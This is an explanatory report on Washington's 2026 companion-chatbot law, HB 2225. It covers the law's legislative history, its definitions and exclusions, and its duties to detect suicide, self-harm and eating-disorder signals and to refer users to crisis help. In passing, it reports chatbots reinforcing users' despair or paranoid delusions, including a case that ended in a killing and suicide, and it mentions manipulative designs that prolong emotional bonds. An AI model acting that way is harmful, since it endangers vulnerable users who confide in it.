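# Washington HB 2225: crisis-response and self-harm safeguards for chatbot users

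## What the law does and how it came about

House Bill 2225 is a Washington State law on AI companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a relationship with their users. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then, anyone in Washington who opens such a chatbot should see a notice that it is artificially generated and not human, both at the start and at least every three hours during the conversation. A company may not offer the chatbot in the state unless it runs a procedure for detecting when a user writes about suicide or self-injury and referring that user to crisis help.

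Most users will see only the notices, because the crisis procedure isn't visible until someone needs it. But the procedure requires far more of the companies, and most of the hard questions about the law concern it.

As enacted, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) defines an AI companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". In *AI Companion Chatbots Under Review*, Katy Ruckle (2025), the state's chief privacy officer, described such products as remembering the user, expressing something like emotion and carrying on a personal dialogue over time. The law defines an "operator" as whoever makes the chatbot available, or controls access to it, for users in Washington.

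The law repeatedly uses two clinical terms, suicidal ideation and self-harm. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's own life, from a passing wish not to wake up to a settled plan. The legislature did not define that term, but it defined self-harm as intentional self-injury "with or without the intent to cause death". The definition therefore covers people who injure themselves to relieve distress and may have no wish to die, whom an operator would miss if it watched only for talk of suicide.

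Most Americans will have heard of 988, the number of the national Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which people can reach by phone, text or online chat. As Ruckle explained, it serves people in any kind of emotional distress, as well as those worried about someone else, and it has interpreters for more than 240 languages and dialects. The act does not mention 988, but it calls for referral to resources such as "a suicide hotline or crisis text line", and the Lifeline is both.

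### From the governor's request to chapter 168

The legislature gave its reasons in the act's first section. It acknowledged that companion chatbots may have benefits, such as accessible emotional support. It also found that they can imitate empathy, affection or intimacy in a way that social media and video games cannot. For minors, it found, this may result in emotional dependency, exposure to sexual material or "reinforcement of harmful ideation, including self-harm or suicide".

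These findings cite no study and do not quantify the danger. Individual cases did more to persuade legislators. In October 2025, Ruckle listed three lawsuits by parents whose children had died by suicide after using companion chatbots. *Washington state lawmakers look to protect minors from AI chatbots* (Sanford, 2026) reports that such lawsuits and news reports of the deaths alarmed Senator Lisa Wellman, who sponsored the Senate's version of the bill. The article also cites the nonprofit Common Sense Media, according to which about one in three teenagers had used AI companions for social interaction and relationships.

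Ferguson requested the bill and made it one of his priorities for the session. Representative Callan and thirty co-sponsors prefiled the first text, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2025), on 31 December 2025. The House Committee on Technology, Economic Development, and Veterans held the bill's public hearing on 14 January 2026.

Beau Perschbacher, the governor's senior policy adviser, told the committee that Ferguson had read the reports of teenage suicide and brought up his own children when discussing AI. Katie Davis, co-director of the University of Washington's Center for Digital Youth, described "a new set of manipulative designs" that keep teenagers talking about highly personal things. Another witness, Jon Pincus, writes in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* that Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition also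 spoke in support. Pincus, who runs a privacy newsletter, registered as neither for nor against the bill. He thought the harms were real and the bill was too weak, mainly because its ban on manipulative techniques protected only minors, but he still urged the committee to pass it.

Amy Harris of the Washington Technology Industry Association spoke against the bill. She said it imposed "sweeping liability on companies for human behavior they do not control" and that legislators were working from "rare, horrific outliers". The findings contain no figures, so they do not rebut her claim that such cases are rare. But rarity is a weaker objection to a crisis procedure than to a ban, because the procedure places little burden on ordinary users, and hotlines also exist for events that are rare in any one person's life.

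Other objections concerned enforcement and drafting. Sanford (2026), in *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots*, reported that Aodhan Downey, of a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, disliked the provision that lets individuals sue. Downey also worried that obeying one state's law might put a developer in breach of another's. The Reason Foundation, a think tank, shared the aim of protecting minors but called the definitions and requirements vague in its written comment of 26 February, *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026). Character.ai, a companion-chatbot company that had just agreed to settle a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's death, took no side in public. Its head of safety engineering said the company was reviewing the proposal and would welcome working with lawmakers.

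The committee approved a substitute text on 23 January, and the House passed the bill by 69 votes to 28 on 17 February, the last day before a legislative cutoff. By then the Senate had already passed Wellman's companion bill, SB 5984, by 38 to 11, according to PolicyRisk's *Washington SB 5984*. Legislators kept both bills moving for a while, presumably to finish with whichever got floor time first, a guess made in *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots)* in Pincus's newsletter, The Nexus of Privacy. As a result, HB 2225 went through the Senate without its own hearing there.

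The Senate amended the House bill and passed it 43 to 5 on 6 March. The House accepted the changes 74 to 21 on 11 March. The governor signed the bill on 24 March, and it became chapter 168 of the 2026 laws, according to Bill Sponsor's *Washington House Bill 2225*. A separate Senate bill, SB 5984, lapsed.

Opposition in the House shrank as the bill advanced, and some of the bill's critics later voted for it. Representative Barnard, the committee's ranking minority member, had offered a rival text that Pincus attacked for weakening enforcement. The Senate rejected an amendment from Senator Boehnke on the day of the vote. Both legislators voted yes on final passage, according to the roll calls in FastDemocracy's *Concerning regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots*.

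### What the act contains

After the findings and definitions, section 3 of the act requires operators to notify users that a chatbot is not human and to take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming to be human, even when a user asks. Section 4 applies when the operator knows that a user is a minor or when the chatbot is directed to minors. The operator must then repeat the notice at least every hour and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content and techniques that prolong an emotional bond, such as making the user feel guilty for saying goodbye or encouraging them to keep secrets from their parents. Section 5 covers suicide and self-harm for users of every age. Section 6 makes any violation an unfair or deceptive practice under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, which both the attorney general and private individuals can enforce. The remaining provisions are administrative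 and include a clause that keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down part of it.

Legislators tightened several of these rules between December and March. The bill as filed required operators to tell users that a chatbot was not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. The enacted law requires every operator to tell every user. Under the filed bill, minors would have received reminders only every three hours, like adults. Legislators also expanded the list of manipulative techniques from three entries to eight, and removed a notice in committee drafts that the chatbot is not a health care professional.

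### No protocol, no chatbot

Section 5 opens by barring any operator from offering an AI companion chatbot unless the operator "maintains and implements" a protocol for noticing and responding when users express suicidal thoughts or talk of harming themselves. The operator must do both, so a well-written policy that was never built into the product would fail the test, and a set of filters that nobody had organised into a protocol probably would too.

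The protocol must have three parts:

- reasonable methods for identifying expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, "including eating disorders";
- responses, automated or from a human being, that refer the user to appropriate crisis resources;
- reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing content that encourages self-harm or describes how to commit it.

Suppose a user writes that everyone would be better off without them. The sentence contains no word for suicide, so the operator needs a method that can recognize the meaning. The user should then receive a referral to a crisis line. If the user goes on to ask about ways of hurting themselves, the third part applies, and the operator's safeguards should keep the chatbot from explaining how.

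An operator must have a protocol before it can offer a chatbot, so one without a protocol breaks the law from the first day, even if no user is ever in danger. One missed message does not seem to be enough to prove a violation, since the law requires only reasonable methods of detection. The referral duty has no such qualifier, so an operator whose system recognised a suicidal message but sent no referral would have a much harder time defending itself.

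The legislature softened this requirement after the first draft. As filed, the bill required operators to prevent content "encouraging or describing self-harm", with no mention of reasonable measures. No operator of a system that generates new text for each user could guarantee that. The word "describing" might also have covered a novel's plot summary or an account of someone's recovery. The enacted wording covers descriptions only if they explain how to commit self-harm. Harris's complaint about outcomes that companies cannot predict is weaker against the enacted version than against the one she testified on.

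Operators must also disclose the details of the protocol on their websites and inside any app that carries the chatbot. The disclosure must include the safeguards they use to detect and respond to these messages, and the number of crisis referral notifications they issued in the preceding calendar year. The bill as filed required this disclosure only on websites.

### Washington among the states

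Washington modeled much of HB 2225 on California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws of this kind. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists New York, California and Hawaii, whose laws are already in effect, and nine states whose laws start in 2027: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists sixteen enacted statutes in fifteen states because it includes narrower measures, such as Utah's law on mental-health chatbots.

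All twelve laws require a protocol for suicidal users, and most, including Washington's, forbid operators to offer a chatbot without one. Tobey and colleagues point out that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require operators to escalate their response when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon ties the further steps to "clinical best practices and expertise", and Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. Washington's act has no escalation step, and its only standard is the word "reasonable". This makes it one of the looser laws on crisis protocols, and an operator that serves both Washington and Oregon may well build a single protocol to Oregon's terms. Washington is stricter about chatbots that claim to be human, since its rule against them protects adults as well as children.

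Two larger states went further than Washington to protect children in the autumn of 2026. California's Adam's Law makes operators determine each user's age or treat everyone as a minor (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). A New York law signed on 28 October prohibits a dozen "unsafe" companion features for users under 18 (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

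Washington's act directs no agency to write rules, so operators first decide for themselves what counts as reasonable, and courts judge it later. In Colorado, by contrast, the attorney general published proposed rules for that state's law in August. Washington's attorney general, Nick Brown, joined a bipartisan group of states in filing a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *AG Brown seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* describes the notice as a call to protect children and consumers in any sale of the company. The filing concerns one company's assets and gives operators no guidance on what a sufficient protocol would include.

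## Which chatbots, companies and users are covered

A company has to run the crisis procedure and show the notices only if its product meets the act's definition of an AI companion chatbot and people in Washington use it for personal purposes. The definition covers many more products than the few chatbots marketed as companions. It probably includes the general assistants that most people use, though lawyers who have written about the act disagree on this.

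### What makes a chatbot a companion

A product must meet every part of the definition. It must be an AI system, a term the Washington State Legislature limited to machine learning and related technologies that train statistical models on data. A bot that follows a handwritten script and has no trained model therefore seems to fall outside the act.

The system must also have a natural language interface, so that people type or speak to it in ordinary sentences instead of picking from menus. Its responses must be adaptive and human-like, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features", which are human traits such as a name, a face or a claim to feel tired. The word "including" suggests that these features are one way of being human-like and not a separate requirement, so a company probably can't avoid the act by removing the chatbot's name and avatar. Nearly every chatbot built on a large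 language model meets the requirements described so far.

Whether a chatbot is covered therefore depends mostly on the last part of the definition, the ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The legislature defined neither "relationship" nor "interaction". The rule on notices requires operators to show one when "the interaction" begins and repeat it while the interaction continues, so an interaction must be something like a session, not a single message. On that reading, a bot with memory could sustain a relationship more easily than one that loses everything when the user closes the window. Pinto and Nalaschi (2026), in *Washington Legislature Passes Consumer-Facing Interactive AI Bill with Private Right of Action*, argue that the definition could cover many common chatbots as long as they recognize users between sessions.

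Memory alone does not amount to a relationship, since a dentist's booking system also remembers its patients. A chatbot that remembers a user's divorce and replies warmly when the subject comes up again is much closer to one, and the definition requires only that the system be able to keep this up. The company's purpose in selling the product doesn't matter, nor does how most people use it. An assistant marketed for email and spreadsheets qualifies if it could sustain a relationship with the minority of users who want one. If a particular user had switched the memory off, that would not obviously help the company.

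California's definition is similar but adds that the chatbot must be capable of meeting a user's social needs. This looks like an extra condition, since California joined it to the rest with "and". Washington left it out, which would make Washington's definition the broader of the two. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) suggests instead that the phrase may widen California's law.

### The narrower test that legislators dropped

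The bill's original test was much narrower. Under the text that the Washington State Legislature received in December 2025, a system counted as a companion only if it simulated a sustained human-like relationship by keeping information from earlier sessions to personalize the conversation, asking unprompted personal or emotional questions, and carrying on a continuing dialogue about matters personal to the user. The committee's version, the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), made explicit that a system had to do "all of the following". A general assistant that waits for the user to speak first would not have been covered, because it does not ask unprompted questions.

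Pincus warned the committee that an unscrupulous developer could avoid coverage for a real companion app by having the chatbot make leading statements instead of asking unprompted questions. For example, the chatbot might say it would like to ask something but isn't sure the user wants it to. If the user tells it to go ahead, the question is no longer unprompted. Pincus wanted legislators to reword or delete the requirement about unprompted questions.

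CCIA (2026), the technology trade association that Downey represents, objected to the same phrase for the opposite reason. In its comments on the Senate companion bill, it called "personal or emotion-based questions" open-ended and subjective. It asked whether the definition would cover customer-service bots, productivity tools with a conversational interface, or wellness apps that respond to users' goals and progress, and it requested "precise narrowing".

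The phrase was removed, but the definition became broader. On 17 February the House adopted a striking amendment from Callan, which replaced the bill's whole text, according to FastDemocracy. The version the House then passed, as published by the Washington State Legislature, contains the current definition. That definition closed Pincus's loophole and gave CCIA's members more cause for concern than the wording they had complained about.

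Oregon kept the older approach. According to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Oregon's law applies to systems "designed to simulate" a platonic, intimate or romantic relationship or companionship, and lists nearly the same three behaviours as Washington's first draft. An assistant that remembers its users but never raises an emotional topic on its own could fall under Washington's law but not Oregon's. An operator that builds one crisis protocol for both states would still need Washington's definition to decide which products must have it.

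### The four exclusions

The act then takes four kinds of product back out, and each exclusion has conditions that a modern chatbot can easily fail.

The first exclusion covers bots that a business uses only for its operations, for productivity and analysis of source information, for internal research, for technical assistance or for customer service. Such a bot is exempt if it "does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions and generate outputs" likely to elicit emotional responses. The exclusion for voice devices has almost the same condition, but with "or" in place of "and".

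An airline's customer-service bot might have a name, a cheerful manner and a memory of each traveller's past trips. If either remembering customers or stirring their emotions is enough to disqualify a bot, the airline could lose its exclusion because of the memory alone. If only doing both disqualifies it, the airline keeps the exclusion as long as the bot's messages are unlikely to stir emotions. Pinto and Nalaschi favour the second reading, and the text supports them. For voice devices, legislators wrote "or" where they evidently meant "neither", so "and" presumably means something different here.

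Pinto and Nalaschi's point about the definition of a companion chatbot is a second argument for leniency. The definition already includes sustaining a relationship, so a business bot that can't sustain one needs no exclusion. If sustaining a relationship were enough to lose the exclusion, the exclusion would apply only to the few bots that could sustain one but don't. Courts are usually reluctant to read a provision as having almost no effect.

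The exclusion also depends on emotional responses, which the legislature did not define. The committee's version depended on "emotional simulation", meaning what the bot acts out, which a company can control, but the enacted version depends on what the user is likely to feel. A message from an insurer's bot refusing to cover a cancer treatment will elicit an emotional response however flat the wording. A court would probably look for attachment, or something near it, rather than just any feeling, but the exclusion contains no such limit. BakerHostetler's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) advises companies with purely functional chatbots to consider safeguards that stop users from building an ongoing relationship with the bot. The airline might only need to keep its bot from retaining information about the traveller between conversations, which should take the bot outside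 the definition altogether.

The act excludes game characters that are limited to replies about the game and "cannot" discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on unrelated topics. An innkeeper in a fantasy game who talks only about swords and dragons qualifies for the exclusion, but not if the character can also talk with a player about depression. "Cannot" is a hard standard for a character that runs on a language model to meet, because players enjoy talking such characters out of their restrictions. It also gives studios a reason not to have the innkeeper respond to a distressed player and mention a crisis line, since doing so would weaken the claim that the character can't discuss mental health. Even without the exclusion, the act applies only if the innkeeper can sustain a relationship from one session to the next.

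The voice-device exclusion covers only assistants in stand-alone consumer devices that work as a speaker and voice command interface, such as smart speakers. It doesn't cover assistants on phones or in browsers. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) therefore overstates the exclusion when it lists "general virtual assistants" among the things the act leaves out. A smart speaker also loses the exclusion if it sustains a relationship with its owner, even if nothing it says is emotionally moving.

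Educational tools are exempt only if they are narrowly tailored, operate in school or instructional settings, serve only specific curriculum-aligned objectives, and offer no open-ended companionship. A tutor limited to teaching fractions should qualify, but not a homework helper that also lets students talk about a bad day at school. The House version excluded educational entities, and chatbots "used specifically for educational purposes", from the definition of an operator. The Senate replaced that broader exclusion with the present one, so a university that gives its students a general assistant may now be an operator.

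Washington has no exclusion for health care, whereas Oregon exempts software that operates solely to support patient or resident care in a facility. A therapy app is one of the easier cases to classify. It remembers what the user said last week, asks how things have gone since, and talks about little except personal matters, so it would probably have met even the narrow test in the first draft. CCIA's wellness app is harder to classify, but if it converses freely and remembers the user from one week to the next, its health purpose does not exempt it.

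### Companies that build on someone else's model

The act defines an operator as whoever "makes available or controls access to" the chatbot, with no minimum size or revenue and no requirement to have an office in the state. A hobbyist who puts a companion app online for anyone to use appears to qualify. The phrase "users in this state" seems to refer to where users are, not where they live, so it would cover a tourist in Seattle.

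Many companion apps run on a model that another company built. A start-up might design the character, the app and the accounts, and pay an AI lab for each reply its model generates. The start-up is clearly an operator. Whether the lab is also an operator depends on wording that the legislature changed.

The first draft also counted anyone who "develops" a companion chatbot as an operator. A separate section exempted "underlying general purpose AI models" unless a company directly offered, configured or deployed them as a companion, or they behaved as one. The House removed both the word "develops" and the exemption when it rewrote the bill in February. A lab that makes an underlying model therefore has no exemption, but developing a model or chatbot doesn't by itself make it an operator.

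The remaining question is whether the lab "controls access", since it could cut off the start-up tomorrow and the companion would stop working. The better answer is probably that the lab controls access to a model while the start-up controls access to the chatbot. But the lab would have to win that argument, whereas the early drafts would have given it an exemption to cite. Someone suing the lab could add that the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 5984* (2026) combined the new, broader definition with the old exemption, so legislators had such a text available and enacted the one without it. That is weak evidence of their intent, because they may have thought the exemption unnecessary once "develops" was removed.

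The exemption would have given a lab's own assistant less protection, because it covered underlying models rather than finished products and did not apply wherever a model behaved as a companion.

### Personal use, including at work

The act defines a user as a natural person who interacts with the chatbot "for personal use" and isn't its operator, its developer or an agent of either.

Pinto and Nalaschi conclude that the act doesn't cover AI that employees use for internal business purposes, or products that one business supplies to another. Gluck says more cautiously that the definition may exclude workplace uses. That caution seems right, because the definition depends on how the AI is used, not on who pays for the account. An employee who has the company's assistant tidy up a contract isn't a user under the act, but arguably becomes one when telling it about a failing marriage.

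If that assistant remembers the conversation, the employer can't safely rely on the business exclusion either, because that exclusion requires the bot to serve only business purposes. A workplace policy against personal conversations would help show the bot's purpose, but it wouldn't stop people from having them.

### How far the definition reaches

Mayer Brown thinks the new laws in Washington and Oregon each cover "a potentially broad swath of operators". Gluck thinks definitions based on what a chatbot can do, like Washington's and California's, may cover tutors and assistants whose main function isn't companionship. BakerHostetler, however, takes the exclusions as evidence that the legislature wanted a narrow definition.

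Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* also leans toward a narrow reading of the law. It suggests that businesses judge whether a bot is covered by considering, among other things, whether its primary purpose is business or social. That is a reasonable way to estimate risk, but the definition doesn't mention primary purpose, and a business purpose supports an exclusion only when it is the bot's sole purpose.

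The narrow reading has some support. The legislature chose the word "companion", and its findings focus on imitated empathy and intimacy. Callan described the danger as a chatbot "becoming your best friend" (Kiowa County Press, *How Washington state lawmakers want to regulate AI*). A judge could interpret "relationship" in that light and decide that remembering a user's favourite programming language isn't enough.

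Still, the broad reading is stronger. Legislators replaced their original test, which would have left out most general assistants. They had also heard that the danger extended beyond companion apps, since both cases in Pincus's follow-up email to the committee involved ChatGPT users. The act probably applies to companies that offer a general assistant with memory.

Complaints about vagueness have limited bearing on this. CCIA objected to words that the House later removed, although "relationship" and "emotional responses" are not much more precise. The Reason Foundation complained after the House had rewritten the bill, but its examples came from the duties toward minors, such as preventing "suggestive dialogue", and it considered the crisis protocol "far more concrete".

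Bills in some other states had exemptions that could exclude the most popular chatbots. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho as they stood in March 2026. All resembled Oregon's law, and all except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have spared companies such as Meta and Google. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The company did not respond to questions about the exemptions or its part in drafting them. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group that counts Google among its members, said he had seen no model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see".

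Washington was not one of the six states, and its act has no such exemption. The act applies the same definition to a chatbot inside a messaging app or search engine as to one with its own app.

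## Recognising suicidal thoughts, self-harm and eating disorders

A covered chatbot has to detect that a user may need a crisis line before it can refer them to one. The act requires only "reasonable methods" for this and does not specify a technique, clinical test or minimum accuracy.

The methods must identify expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, so the operator is responsible only for what users write or say. A user who is planning suicide but talks to the chatbot only about football has expressed nothing the operator could identify. Detecting these expressions is easier than predicting who will attempt suicide, but it is still harder than it sounds.

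### "Reasonable" and "evidence-based" methods

The California, Oregon and Hawaii laws call for "evidence-based" methods, while Washington's calls for "reasonable" ones. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires a protocol that uses evidence-based methods to detect suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent in what the user enters. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) requires such methods for measuring suicidal ideation and the risk of self-harm.

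In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the phrase appears in the section on annual reports and covers only suicidal ideation. A company could argue that the clause governs how operators count cases, not how the chatbot detects them. Tobey and colleagues overlooked this clause when they wrote that Hawaii's law is the only one besides Oregon's that refers even indirectly to clinical practice.

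None of the three legislatures defined the phrase. Colorado's law also uses it, and the state's attorney general has proposed a definition. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a method qualifies only if researchers have validated it empirically and tested its reliability, validity, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the method identifies, and specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it correctly does not flag. The department issued an interim draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained for the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules would arrive only shortly before they take effect on 1 January.

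The August draft's examples of acceptable methods include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and the ninth item of the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire. Both rely on a person answering questions from a clinician or on a form. The PHQ-9 item, for instance, asks how often in the past two weeks someone has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. A chatbot's detector has to work with whatever the user writes, so a study validating the questionnaire provides little evidence of how well the detector works. An operator could have the chatbot ask the questions once a message raises concern, or pay clinicians to apply the scale to a sample of conversations and measure how often the detector's results match theirs.

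Some companies use "evidence-based" more loosely. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has published a protocol whose "Evidence-based Methods" section lists in-house expertise, consultation with outside partners, evidence-based frameworks and best practices in trust and safety. The section cites no study of the detector and gives no accuracy figure. That may be enough if "evidence-based" means informed by research, but it wouldn't meet the definition in Colorado's August draft.

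In an Oregon court, a plaintiff could ask who tested the operator's detection method, on what kind of users and with what result. An operator that wrote its own list of alarming words and never tested it would have a poor answer, even if its competitors did the same. A Washington court would focus more on the company's conduct. It could ask what the operator knew about the danger, which better methods the operator could have afforded, what similar companies were doing, whether the operator tested its system before launch, and whether it fixed failures that users reported.

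Gluck calls Washington's standard more flexible and expects it to allow more variation. It does seem easier for a small start-up to meet, since the company could defend a decent off-the-shelf detector without commissioning a validation study. However, "reasonable" could be the stricter standard for a company whose detector did well in a study but works badly in its product. If the operator's own records show the detector missing its users' messages, a favourable result on somebody else's data is a weak defence in Washington, though it might be a strong one in Oregon.

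### Where self-harm begins and ends

Washington's law, unlike California's and Oregon's, defines self-harm. Gluck finds the definition, intentional self-injury, rather minimal. Oregon's law covers "self-harm ideation or intent", which includes a user who wants to cut themselves tonight. Washington's covers "expressions of self-harm", and a very literal reader could argue that this excludes the same user because no self-injury has happened yet. A court would be unlikely to accept that argument, since the safeguards would then apply only after an injury. It is less clear whether the law covers a user who mentions having cut themselves in high school twenty years ago, because the wording fits but there is much less reason for a crisis referral.

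Eating disorders do not fit the definition of self-harm well. Someone with anorexia usually restricts food out of fear of gaining weight, not to injure themselves, and the disorder is an illness rather than an act. Yet the detection clause requires methods for identifying self-harm "including eating disorders". The better reading is that operators must look for eating disorders in general, since the Washington State Legislature provided that its definitions apply "unless the context clearly requires otherwise". An operator might argue that it needs to look only for users who starve or purge to hurt themselves, but that reading would make the phrase about eating disorders almost redundant.

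The act mentions eating disorders only in the clause on detection, not in the clauses on crisis referrals and harmful replies. This makes the requirement to detect an eating disorder clearer than what should happen next.

The act's statement of intent calls for safeguards that detect and respond to emotional crisis as well as suicidal ideation and self-harm, but section 5 never mentions emotional crisis. Someone having a panic attack or sobbing over a divorce is in an emotional crisis but may have no thought of suicide or self-injury. The operator probably has no duty to detect that person, because courts use statements of intent to interpret unclear words and rarely to add duties. The statement could still lead a court to find that section 5 covers a borderline message such as "I can't do this any more".

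The drafting history makes it fairly certain that the act does not cover threats to other people. The bill the House passed in February required a protocol for "expressions of harm by users", which, read literally, would include a student threatening a classmate. But its list of what the protocol had to contain already said "self-harm". The Senate changed "harm" to "self-harm" in the opening duty, the disclosure rule and the statement of intent.

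Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) recounts a Wall Street Journal report about a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. If someone like him used a covered chatbot in Washington, the operator would need methods for identifying what he wrote about suicide, but not what he wrote about his mother.

Some other states' protocols do cover violence against others, according to Tobey and colleagues. A related rule in Hawaii requires operators to take reasonable measures against outputs that encourage a user to seriously injure someone else. That rule governs what the chatbot produces, so an operator could follow it without any system for detecting threats.

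### Methods of detection

Suppose a user writes, "I've found a good home for the dog. It's a relief to have everything settled." The user might be moving to a flat that doesn't allow pets, or might be putting their affairs in order before suicide.

The simplest detector flags any message that contains a listed word or phrase, such as "suicide" or "kill myself". This is fast and inexpensive, and anyone can inspect the list, but it would miss the message about the dog, which contains none of the listed phrases. It would also miss misspellings and substitutes such as "unalive", which people adopted partly to get around filters on social media. And it would flag a student asking about the ending of *Romeo and Juliet*. A company that can afford to run a large language model would have trouble defending a keyword list as its only method, though the list may be useful as a first pass.

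A message classifier is a model trained on examples labelled by people. It gives each new message a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score counts as an alert. A lower threshold catches more people at risk but also flags more people who are fine. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes cases in which ChatGPT failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was. The company responded by adjusting the thresholds. Changing the threshold would not resolve the dog example, however, because that message is ambiguous on its own.

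A conversation-level classifier also analyses the surrounding messages. If the user wrote an hour earlier that they were tired of being a burden to everyone, the message about the dog becomes alarming. Anthropic uses a classifier of this kind on Claude.ai, a small AI model that scans active conversations for possible suicidal ideation and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, this system is separate from Claude and triggers the crisis banner on its own.

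The remark about being a burden might also have come on Monday, in a different chat from Thursday's message about the dog. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a way to connect the two messages. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use these notes in a later conversation if they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalization.

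The chatbot model can also do some of the detecting. It already processes the conversation to reply, and unlike a silent classifier, it can ask the user what "everything settled" means. Anthropic trains Claude for such moments by rewarding appropriate replies, and adds guidance to the system prompt, the instructions Claude receives before every conversation on Claude.ai.

Relying on the chatbot alone to recognise these signs is risky. A model tends to stay consistent with its own earlier messages, so one that has spent an hour agreeing with a user's despair may continue to agree. In a companion app, the model also has to play a character, which presumably makes it even harder to change tone. A separate classifier doesn't have to stay in character, and it gives the operator a simple event to count when it publishes its referral numbers.

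Human review comes last because it is slow and expensive. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets a user name an adult whom ChatGPT may alert. Automated monitoring first looks for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case, and ChatGPT notifies the contact only if the reviewers share the concern. Washington's act doesn't require human review.

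A reasonable protocol will probably combine several of these methods. A keyword list is easy to add to a classifier, and using both protects users when one fails. The act doesn't require an operator to copy OpenAI or Anthropic. But once large companies have publicly described their conversation-level detection, a smaller competitor will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected it to look beyond single messages.

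### How well detection works

Companies have published many scores for how chatbots handle suicidal thoughts, self-harm and eating disorders, but nearly all of these measure the quality of the chatbot's replies, which is only indirect evidence of detection. When a user only hints that they need help, a good reply suggests that the model recognised the hint, but a bad reply doesn't prove that it missed it, because it may have recognised the danger and responded clumsily.

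In Anthropic's tests from late 2025, its models did better on single messages than in longer conversations. The company wrote artificial single messages in which the risk was clear, and its three newest models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of them. They also refused almost none of the harmless requests, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. In longer conversations, where a user revealed more over time, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%.

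Anthropic also took real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly and had newer models continue them from the middle. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. Conversations that built up slowly were still harder for the models than a single plain statement. The longer tests also graded tact, such as whether Claude offered resources without being overbearing, so a failure did not always mean that Claude had missed a sign of risk.

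OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a similar improvement. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the company's automated graders found that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so its failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that its work on context had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% where the signs were spread over several conversations. It did not give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how many people still did not get a safe response. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

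There is less outside evidence. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. When the testers signalled a crisis or self-harm, Claude offered crisis resources, and it held firm when they pushed back or tried to change the subject. A crisis is probably easier to recognise when a tester is signalling it than when a teenager is half trying to hide it. DRG News (2025) mentions a study in *Psychiatric Services* that found inconsistencies in how three popular chatbots handled questions about suicide.

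Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's posts give a detector's sensitivity and specificity in everyday use, the figures a court would most want. One reason is that people at risk are a very small share of users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 users would contain about 15 such people, too few for a good estimate of how many a detector misses. Finding 300 would require checking about 200,000 users' conversations. Companies therefore rely heavily on constructed tests, in which every case is hard or relevant.

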